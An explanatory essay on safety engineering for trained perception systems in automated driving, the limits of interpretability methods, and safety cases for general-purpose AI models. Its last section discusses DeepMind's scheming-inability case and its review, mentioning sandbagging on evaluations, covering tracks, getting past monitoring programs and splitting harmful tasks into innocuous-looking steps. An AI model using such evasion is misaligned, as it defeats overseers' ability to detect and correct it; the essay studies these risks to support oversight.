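Trackers keep a record of objects between images, so they can bridge short gaps in detection. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and happened 5% of the time, fourteen in a row would practically never happen. But if something about the stopped car makes it hard to detect, all fourteen could have the same cause.

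Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, built a safety case template that makes engineers state such assumptions. It connects the error rate on single images to the probability of a crash:

P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ r + Σᵢ (eᵢ × mᵢ × cᵢ).

Each i pairs a driving scenario with a pattern of errors that could be dangerous in it. For a left turn across traffic, e is how often the car is in that situation, m is the probability of a dangerous series of errors, such as repeatedly failing to detect the oncoming vehicle, and c is the probability that this series ends in a crash. The term r covers everything the listed scenarios leave out.

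Engineers then split m by viewing condition and choose a separate formula for each condition for going from single images to a series. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from one image to the next. But if the oncoming car's surface reflects light badly, the errors will continue from image to image, so multiplying their probabilities would be wrong.

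The template's mathematics is sound if its inputs are, and its structure stays the same after retraining because only the measured error rates change. It takes r from the system-level hazard analysis. Salay and colleagues suggest that a team could start from an American list of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and base r on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes crashes by human drivers are a good guide to crashes by automated ones. Human drivers seldom brake hard for a traffic cone they have mistaken for a person, so the list may underrepresent crashes caused by such mistakes.

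ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict requirement between redundant subsystems if those subsystems are independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division inside a single large network, with separate branches for the camera and for lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The paper leaves checking the branches' independence to future work. The implementation it sketches also merges the lidar data with the camera image before a single encoder processes both, so a fault in that encoder could affect the processing of data from both sensors.

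### Working backwards from the controller

Engineers can derive the detector's requirement instead of guessing it if they have a model of everything else. They work out which detector outputs would keep the whole system safe, and make those outputs the requirement. In the earlier formula for requirement sufficiency, they fix the system goal and the other component goals, then calculate the detector's goal.

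Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The method has three main steps:

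1. The engineers model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states. In the simplest version there are three bands for position and three for heading, so the network can give nine different estimates.
2. They check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct. Any failure here comes from the controller or the aircraft, not from the network.
3. They then allow every possible estimate, right or wrong, and let an algorithm work backwards from the unsafe states. It removes the estimates that could lead to one and keeps all the others.

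The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the modelled system is safe if and only if the camera and network together satisfy this assumption. For example, if the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates, so the network may give any of those three, including two wrong ones. This requirement is looser than "estimate the position correctly", and every part of it comes from the need to keep the aircraft safe.

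The calculation remained practical for finer models. With 101 position bands, the controller and aircraft model had 92,709 states, and the algorithm took about 82 seconds to produce an assumption with 301 states.

The proof doesn't cover the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal check of the network infeasible because it is too large and because nobody can precisely model the camera and every change in the light. Instead, they can test the network on labelled images. The proof also depends on the aircraft model, in which an aircraft that starts on the centre line and always receives the command "go straight" stays there, whereas a real aircraft can drift in a crosswind.

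Later work divides the problem the same way. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract that must meet two conditions: it must allow every output the real network produces in some part of its environment, and the system must remain safe whichever allowed output it receives. Engineers can prove the second condition from a model. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) simplifies that proof by treating each output as the true value plus an error, so engineers need only a limit on the error. They still need evidence from data that the real network stays within that limit.

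*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that such contracts can't quantify how safe the system is when the network violates them, and that a change in lighting can alter a network's output considerably. For each true state, the paper instead assigns a probability to every possible output. Engineers can then calculate a probability of failure, though its accuracy is limited by the data behind those probabilities.

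For the pedestrian detector, a contract might require that if a pedestrian is in the car's path at 25 m, at least one of the next four outputs reports a person. This is better than specifying a 5% miss rate because it covers the four outputs together, without assuming that misses are independent. But to test it, someone has to label the images in which a pedestrian is present, so the labels still determine who counts as a pedestrian.

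A system's design can sometimes make a trained component's errors harmless. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, consider a car that brakes for the vehicle in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a trained camera system, and uses the middle of the three values. The radar's maker guarantees the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three values are close to the true distance, so the middle value must be close too, whatever the camera system reports.

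Vin and colleagues can therefore prove accuracy in those conditions and use their simulation tests for the others. In two case studies, this gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. The proof assumes that the makers' guarantees are true. Outside the guaranteed conditions, for example behind a narrow vehicle in the rain, the car may depend on the camera system, for which there is only statistical evidence. The approach also works less well for pedestrians, because a radar can measure the distance to an object without identifying it as a person.

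### Monitors while the system runs

If engineers can't prove that a detector meets its requirement, they can monitor its outputs during operation. The assumption for the taxiing aircraft can serve as the monitor. Since the aircraft doesn't know its true position, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated a stricter version that uses only the network's estimates. This version blocks any series of estimates that could lead to an unsafe state in the model.

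A model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft with this monitor stays safe. The team estimated how often the monitor would intervene from error rates measured on 11,108 images. As runs got longer, the probability of violating the assumption approached 1 for both the more accurate network and the less accurate one. This is tolerable if the aircraft can stop on the taxiway and wait, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after the monitor intervenes.

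A braking system has no such obviously safe response. Failing to brake may kill a pedestrian, and braking without cause, called ghost braking, may kill someone in the car or behind it. Borg and colleagues rated ghost braking as potentially fatal and noted that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. To prevent it, they added a monitor they call a safety cage, which includes a second network trained to compress and reconstruct images of pedestrians. If the reconstruction is poor, the monitor treats the object as unlike the training data and stops the car from braking for it.

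On the separate test images, the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, as intended, and false detections within 80 m fell from 330 to 23. But it also rejected some real pedestrians, and the share of missed pedestrians within 50 m rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the 7% limit.

Of the 2,762 extra misses that the monitor caused across all distances, 2,546 were of the road worker, the only adult man in those test images. No road worker appeared in the training data, and his work clothes may have made him look unusual. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps treating that object as an anomaly, so one wrong rejection can lead to a run of misses. The monitor therefore reduces one hazard but makes the other, missing a person, more likely for road workers, who often have to stand in the road.

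With the monitor, 2.3% of five-image sequences contained two or more misses. The requirement is success in 99% of sequences, so at most 1% may fail. In their test results, however, Borg and colleagues compared the figure with a limit of 3% and recorded the requirement as satisfied. Without the monitor, the detector's figure was 0.13%, well within either limit.

Monitors are also limited because engineers want them to be simpler, and so more trustworthy, than the components they check. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a simpler monitor can detect only some of a component's possible errors. Its monitor focuses on the position and speed errors that matter most for safe distances. For example, a position error of about 1 m can put another car in the wrong lane. Engineers have to decide in advance which errors matter, and they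 need a hazard analysis to do so.

### Repairing a detector in simulation

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) treats each failure as evidence about the requirements as well as the detector. Its framework, REAL, uses Zave and Jackson's relation between environment, specification and requirement. If the system fails in a realistic situation, engineers can change the data, the model or the surrounding system. They can also revise the requirement or their description of the environment.

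They tested REAL on pedestrian braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. The detector was a small version of YOLOv5, the same family of networks that SMIRK uses, trained on a general collection of images. A search program built scenarios from a formal grammar of people, surroundings and behaviour, and favoured those in which the car collided, braked late or braked unnecessarily. They then varied one or two factors at a time, running each test 5 to 25 times. The car consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. It sometimes braked late for adults in bright clothes or in fog.

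| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger network | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Train further on 1,000 labelled examples of children | In scenarios that had always failed, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; in 50% fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100% |
| Retrain briefly on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
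| Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| State limits on visibility, delay and confidence | The requirements became more precise; the team gives no separate collision rate |

The results for children are large enough to be convincing within this simulator, but other conclusions are less secure. The team attributes the larger network's late braking to its extra processing time of 1.6 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 cm in that time, so something else probably contributed. The fog tests used only five runs for each type of pedestrian. A repaired detector that still failed a third of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing all five if the team retested it the same way.

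The additional training images were also simulated, so the detector may have improved partly by fitting the simulator's graphics. The team doesn't report how often the car braked unnecessarily once it began reacting at 30% confidence. This omission is important because an earlier adjustment to the model and its thresholds had reduced missed detections but increased unnecessary braking.

REAL searches only the scenarios that its grammar can describe, and Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that it finds every failure. Ladkin's method is similarly limited to the hazards that a formal vocabulary can express. Someone would have to extend REAL's grammar to include a dog running into the road or a pedestrian who falls. The team also didn't compare REAL with another method or involve outside stakeholders.

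Revising the description of the environment needs particular care. If the car hits a child in fog, the team can declare that the car is not meant to operate in fog. The requirement then holds again, although the car has not changed. That can be reasonable, but it protects children only if the car can recognise fog and slow down or refuse to drive. The team therefore has to add fog detection and analyse how it could fail.

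## Looking for parts inside a trained network

The tests and monitors for the pedestrian detector treat it as a closed box. Leveson and Thomas could analyse the controllers inside the BSCU because its designers had put them there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for comparable parts inside a network after training. They study its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input).

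For hazard analysis, these parts would have to account for all the behaviour that could lead to a hazard. Otherwise an analyst could examine every part and still miss a cause. Someone would also have to test the abstraction mapping between the network's internal states and the analyst's terms, such as "pedestrian in the car's path". Both the parts and the mapping would have to remain valid for new inputs, because every street scene a car's camera records is slightly different.

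### Testing a mapping by swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a way to test such a mapping. A simple model describes a network well if changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the corresponding internal state of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proposed testing this by intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea into a common theory for many interpretability methods.

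An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a place in the network that might hold P, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
2. Run the network on a "source" input, say 4, 7 and 5, and record the state of that place. If the suspicion is right, this state stands for P = 11.
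3. Run the network on a "base" input, say 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the same place with the recorded state.
4. Work out what the simple model predicts. P is now 11 and Z is still 3, so the answer should be 14.
5. Compare this prediction with the network's answer.

If the network still answers 6, the state of that place made no difference. An answer of 16 would suggest that the place holds the whole sum, and 13 would suggest that it holds Y + Z. The researcher repeats the test on many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the simple model agree.

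Formal refinement compares only undisturbed runs of two descriptions. The swap test also checks what happens when an internal state takes a different value, which a hazard analyst wants to know about any part that might fail. But the test covers only the pairs of inputs that someone tries, while a refinement proof covers every run of the model. If each of the three numbers runs from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer could try them all, but camera images have far too many possible pairs for that. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy supports the match on the tested pairs but doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction.

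Even for a task as small as adding three numbers, a simple model can match the network only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, which it trained on the task. For each layer, it considered five possibilities: the network has added nothing yet, it has added one of the three possible pairs, or it has added all three numbers.

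The state that stands for P may also be spread over many neurons. For example, the sum of two neurons' activations might represent P while their difference represents something else. Researchers therefore transform the activations into new coordinates, often by a rotation, before swapping them. Distributed alignment search uses training to look for the rotation under which the swaps agree best with the simple model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that compares two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers could not match groups of its neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the activations.

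Engineers settled on the A320's rule for "on the ground" first, and a landing could then show it to be wrong. In distributed alignment search, however, training adjusts the mapping until the test succeeds, so success is weaker evidence.

### When almost any network matches almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how weak that evidence can become. They proved that if the mapping may be any reversible function, a perfect match always exists under five conditions:

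- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The mapping can succeed by acting as a lookup table. Because different inputs put the network in different states, the swapped state still identifies both the base and the source. The mapping can send that combination to any state from which the network answers 14, whether or not the network computed X + Y. Such a mapping could also match the same network to an algorithm that adds Y and Z first.

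The choice between two such algorithms can be crucial for a hazard analyst. Suppose every pedestrian in a set of test images casts a shadow and nothing else does. An unrestricted mapping could match the detector both to "brake for a person" and to "brake for a shadow", although only the second algorithm fails on an overcast day.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Using these mappings, they found a perfect match to a simple algorithm in untrained networks of every size, whose weights were random. They also found a less accurate match in the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. Because an untrained network can pass this test, passing it is very weak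 evidence about what training has produced.

One remedy is to restrict the mappings, usually to linear ones such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings approached a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) keeps its mapping linear and cites Sutter and colleagues in explaining why.

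Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network does with new inputs. A linear mapping is more likely to predict this because later layers can easily read information in that form. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, a flexible mapping failed on names that were not in its training data, which supports the emphasis on new inputs.

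*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides some positive evidence. It used internal variables to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. On unfamiliar kinds of input, variables with a tested causal role predicted this better than features without one. A safety engineer could therefore treat a missing variable as a warning.

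Restricting the mapping to linear functions means the search can miss anything the network stores in a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model, but they cited a clear example in small recurrent networks. Such misses matter because, for cause coverage, overlooking a real part is usually worse than investigating a false one.

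Linear mappings can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. The last digits produce a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If a researcher finds the state that represents the carry and copies it from the second sum into the first, the first answer should change from 91 to 81.

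The researchers trained a linear mapping, slightly more flexible than a rotation, that produced this effect. They then removed the part of the state that supposedly held the carry. This lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. A carry occurs for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more errors.

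Their explanation is that the mapping had joined two unrelated directions in the network's state. One distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without, and the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. Swapping along the joined direction changes the answer as if it had moved a carry, although the network doesn't normally connect the two. They acknowledge that networks sometimes compensate for a removed part, so the small loss of accuracy is strong evidence but not proof.

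A hazard analyst should therefore ask for a removal test as well as a swap test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network a variable is represented. An engineer needs to know that location to monitor or repair the part.

### How much of a network the parts explain

The swap test needs a hypothesis to start from, so it can't reveal a mechanism that nobody has suspected. Three other methods search for parts more openly:

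- **Sparse autoencoders** rewrite the activations at one point in a network as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested them on ten language models.
- **Circuit tracing** replaces some of a network's layers with more readable features, then traces how the features influence each other and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed it at the AI company Anthropic.
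- **Parameter decomposition** splits the weights themselves into simple pieces, of which the network should need only a few for any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole, but very small, language model.

Their main results use different measures, so the percentages are not comparable across all rows.

| Method | Model | Measure | Result | What remains unexplained |
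|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Qwen-2.5-7B, one layer | Variance of the activations | 99.96% explained | 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4, one layer | Pretraining compute recovered | 10% | Performance gained in the other 90% of training |
| Circuit tracing | 18-layer model | Same most likely next token as the original | 50% of prompts | The other 50% of prompts, and how attention chooses what to move |
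| Parameter decomposition | Four layers, 67 million parameters | Pretraining compute recovered, using only the pieces marked as needed | 8–12% | Performance gained in the last 88–92% of training |

"Pretraining compute recovered" compares the simplified network with earlier stages of the original. A result of 10% means that the simplified network predicts text only as well as the original did after 10% of its training computation. It doesn't mean that researchers understand 10% of the behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues quote the GPT-4 figure from earlier work and warn that comparing the measure between two models assumes that both used their training computation about equally well.

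#### Sparse autoencoders

The first row of the table shows how misleading a high score can be. A few very large activations, which are often much the same whatever the text, make almost all the variance lie along one direction. Let w be that direction's share of the variance, U₁ the unexplained share along it and U₂ the unexplained share everywhere else. The overall unexplained share is

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂.

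If w is 99.9%, U₁ is zero and U₂ is 33%, then U is only 0.033%. An autoencoder can therefore score nearly perfectly while missing a third of the variance that carries most of the content. In the models Delisle and Tan compared, the share missing outside the dominant direction ranged from 12% to 33%. Handling that direction separately reduced Qwen's error by about a third, which still left roughly 22%.

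Training an autoencoder twice on the same network also produces different parts. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the output had no close match in a second run. Delisle and Tan's correction raised the match rate among the top 50 to 73–99.5% in the affected models, but only 44–68% of features recurred across the whole dictionary. Two teams that trained autoencoders on the same network could therefore give a hazard analyst substantially different lists of parts, whereas anyone who took apart the BSCU would find the same two controllers.

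#### Circuit tracing

The 50% figure for circuit tracing comes from a fairly demanding test. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement may be higher on easier text. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the output match the original model's exactly. Those terms are unexplained, and an exact match doesn't guarantee that the original model uses the same mechanism. The effects of changing individual features were generally consistent with the traced graph, with some deviations. Simplifying a graph for human readers usually removes about 90% of its nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

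The method also takes the network's attention patterns as given. These patterns determine what information moves from one word to another. When the model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", the graph showed paths from the last three words to their initials, but "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affected attention, which the graph could not explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention patterns.

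#### Parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter test than removing all the apparently unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter, but removing only one would expose its effect. The same could happen in a detector if one mechanism suppressed the detection of a pedestrian and another usually compensated for it.

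The method therefore trains the pieces to tolerate removal in many combinations, including ones that an optimisation procedure chooses to do the most damage. The decomposition withstood a 20-step search for such combinations but not a 160-step search. The difference from the original output, on a standard measure that is zero for identical outputs, rose from 0.8 to 25.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable. In normal use all the pieces are present, so these failures are not hazards in themselves. But they mean an analyst can't yet set aside every piece marked as unneeded.

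The number of pieces is also a problem. The network uses an average of 205 of its 9,972 active pieces at each position in a text, which is a large simplification, but 205 pieces still form almost 21,000 pairs. An analyst would have to consider interactions between them, because two pieces could be dangerous only as a pair, as the anti-skid function and the autobrake were. Models in ordinary use are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

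#### New inputs and rare outputs

A circuit that explains a model's behavior on one prompt may not explain its behavior on another. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits in three language models as they chose the right name. It found no single circuit for the task, because the circuit could change with the structure of the prompt. The changes were systematic, so researchers may be able to group prompts and study each group. They would still need a reason to think they had found all the groups.

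Rare outputs pose a separate difficulty. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model's computation can reproduce its most likely outputs. But a dangerous output may be an unlikely one.

### Finding one cause and ruling out the others

A partial decomposition can still add to the list of causes. Suppose researchers find a feature in the pedestrian detector that responds to reflective work clothes. Increasing it makes the detector miss people, and removing it restores detection. The analyst can add this cause to the list, look for other clothing with the same effect and write a requirement about it. The finding is useful for this purpose even though a third of the variance remains unexplained, provided it also holds on new images.

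Cause coverage requires the much stronger claim that no other mechanism leads to a listed hazard. The unexplained remainder then matters a great deal, because it could contain such a mechanism. Write the detector's confidence that an image x contains a pedestrian as

f(x) = g(x) + e(x),

where g is what the known parts explain and e is the remainder. Suppose the car brakes when f is above 0.5, and the known parts give at least 0.7 for every pedestrian. If e never reduces the total by more than 0.1, the remainder can't prevent braking. An engineer could use such a limit even without understanding what the remainder does.

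The published measures are mostly averages, which don't provide that limit. A small average error can include large errors on a few images, as with the detector's average miss rate. The limit would also have to hold for untested images, and engineers would have to establish it again after retraining, since the new weights may work differently.

Current results therefore justify adding causes to a hazard analysis, but not claiming cause coverage for a trained component. Researchers could estimate how reliably a search finds dangerous mechanisms by planting faults, such as training a detector to ignore people in yellow coats, and asking a team that doesn't know about the faults to find them. If the team found nine out of ten, then finding no faults in an ordinary detector would be stronger evidence that there are none, although accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

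## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A pedestrian detector has one task, so engineers could work out its requirements from the car's stopping distance. General-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini language models, can write software, summarise contracts and operate other programs. Their developers can't list in advance the tasks people will give them. Some developers have nevertheless begun to use safety cases for these models.

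A safety case for an aircraft's brakes can follow the design, with one branch for the wheel brakes, one for the BSCU and one for the crew. Researchers can't yet divide a large trained network into parts that account for all its behaviour, so developers usually divide the argument by category of risk, by the pathways that could lead to harm, or by the abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

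### What a list of risk categories leaves open

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of risk: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google chose the four areas because early research suggested that severe risk was most likely to arise there. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't rule out severe harm elsewhere.

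The categories can also change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation under misuse, and AI research and misalignment under loss of control.

To conclude from "no category leads to severe harm" that "the model doesn't lead to severe harm", a developer must also show that every path to severe harm falls under some category and that the argument for that category covers the whole path. This condition is a form of hazard coverage, and it can easily fail for paths that combine two categories.

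Suppose one team studies misalignment and concludes that the model can't hide harmful actions from its overseers. Another team studies misuse and concludes that the model refuses to help saboteurs. The first team assumed that the model would act alone, and the second assumed that the model's training had worked. If the model is misaligned and an employee hides what it does, neither argument applies. Similarly, Spera's two agents were dangerous together because each had an ability the other lacked.

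### DeepMind's argument from missing abilities

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a misaligned model covertly pursues its own goals. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were. They did not try to prove that its goals were good, which would be much harder.

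The argument uses two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and about one's own deployment, using those facts to get something done, and looking for more of them. Let H mean that the model causes severe harm by scheming, S that it has stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and A that it has at least basic situational awareness. The argument is then

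H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H.

The argument is valid. If H were true, the first premise would imply that the model has both abilities, but under the second premise, it lacks at least one. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

DeepMind supports the second premise with five tests for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. Suppose the results make someone 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If errors in the two conclusions are independent, the chance that the model lacks at least one ability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. But a model could make both results wrong at once by deliberately performing badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If the two conclusions are always either both right or both wrong, the chance is only 90%. Correlated misses weakened the pedestrian detector's requirement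 in the same way.

No test score can establish the first premise, because it is a claim about every route to severe harm. It resembles the claim that aircraft must come too close before they collide, but that claim follows from geometry, whereas DeepMind's premise depends on an analogy with human employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so AI systems under similar oversight would need similar skill.

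The analogy also assumes that companies oversee AI at least as closely as they oversee people, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself says these assumptions could be wrong, because models can act faster than people, may have more opportunities to cause harm, and may write code that no reviewer fully understands. Developers might also save money by overseeing models less closely.

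### Six reviewers and four months of work

In April 2026 a team of six published an outside review of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026). The team used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported. Each person worked about one day a week for three months, a total of roughly four person-months.

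The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing each other. They then checked its logic, drew a model of the system, worked out ways it could cause harm and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original evidence doesn't justify the case's conclusion. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft. The published review doesn't include a reply from the company.

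Barrett and colleagues praise the safety case for its clear argument, its thoughtful tests and the public release of those tests. They found it more open about its possible weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying AI models. They attribute its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

The first gap is that the case doesn't fully define the system it covers. It refers to "AI model X in deployment Y", but doesn't specify whether X is only the trained network or also includes its memory, its tools and the software that lets it act in several steps. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that can only answer questions in a research laboratory poses different dangers from one that can change the code behind Android.

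The reviewers also found no system safety requirements. An engineer would normally expect a record of hazards with causes and severities, a target for how much to reduce each risk, and a link from each requirement to the test that checks it. DeepMind describes three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) but gives no argument that the list is complete. The missing documents may exist unpublished, since the reviewers had access only to what the company had published.

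The reviewers also name several kinds of risk that fall outside the case or have an unclear place in it: human misuse combined with misalignment, harm from honest mistakes, and harm from many AI systems interacting.

The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow one pattern, in which the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file to finish a task. A model could fail all nine because it is bad at using tools, even if it understands its situation well. The reviewers considered two of the five stealth tests informative: one requires the model to cover its tracks, and the other requires it to get past a monitoring program. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

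Part of the reason is that other software can supply what the model lacks. If a prompt describes the company's network and its monitoring, the model doesn't have to discover them. If a program splits a task into small steps, each step may look harmless to a monitor even when the whole sequence is harmful. The reviewers therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, rather than at least one. The conclusion would then hold even if the first premise were wrong and a model needed only one of the abilities to cause severe harm. For example, if a model could get the information it needed from its prompt, it could cause severe harm without awareness, but it would still need stealth.

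The case may also expire quickly. DeepMind applies it to immediate successors of the tested model within four months. During that time, the company is working to improve its models' ability to plan and to understand other people's beliefs. These abilities make a model more useful but also help it deceive.

### Whether CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the premise

Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents as evidence against the first premise. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Ordinary controls failed in both cases, and neither required exceptional stealth. An appendix adds a third case, in which the trader Jérôme Kerviel built up enormous unauthorised positions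 at the French bank Société Générale.

| Incident | Loss | Did someone deliberately conceal their actions? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone | No |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | No |
| Société Générale, 2008 | About €4.9 billion | Yes |

Whether these cases refute the premise depends on how one reads it. DeepMind's diagram claims that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Taken literally, the claim is refuted by the CrowdStrike outage under the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. Knight Capital's loss doesn't refute it, because it was less than $500 million. DeepMind's own definition, from another paper, is harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", with no exact threshold. By that standard, even the CrowdStrike outage is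 a doubtful counterexample.

Most of DeepMind's text concerns harm through scheming. The engineers at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital were not scheming, so their accidents are not direct counterexamples to the premise in this narrower sense. The accidents do show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and cause enormous damage. A saboteur who could find such a change might need to hide only its purpose, and could later call it a mistake. But the accidents don't show how hard it is to find such a change deliberately, because companies make vast numbers of changes and the public hears mainly about the few errors that got through and did great damage.

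The Société Générale case is the most relevant of the three. Kerviel hid his positions with fictitious trades, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. He wanted to make money for the bank, not damage it, but he evaded its oversight for a long time. DeepMind could answer that this took exceptional stealth, but it would then need a way to measure stealth that doesn't depend on whether the person succeeded. Otherwise "top human-level" would mean "good enough to avoid being caught", and the premise would be true by definition.

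The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. This is broader than the claim in the text because it is not limited to scheming. The reviewers understood this to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The two accidents are strong evidence against the broader claim, because they suggest that an AI coding assistant could cause an outage through an ordinary error, without stealth or awareness. Restricting the claim to scheming would make it easier to defend, but DeepMind would then need a separate argument about mistakes.

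### Requirements without a standard, and decisions before deployment

The reviewers could describe the safety requirements they wanted, but it is harder to say where a developer would get them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) counts "derived safety requirements" among the most significant challenges for advanced AI. In aviation, the term covers requirements that arise from design decisions. The paper uses it for requirements that engineers work out from the obligations in laws and industry standards. Developers of general-purpose models have few such standards to start from, and they have no written design of the network.

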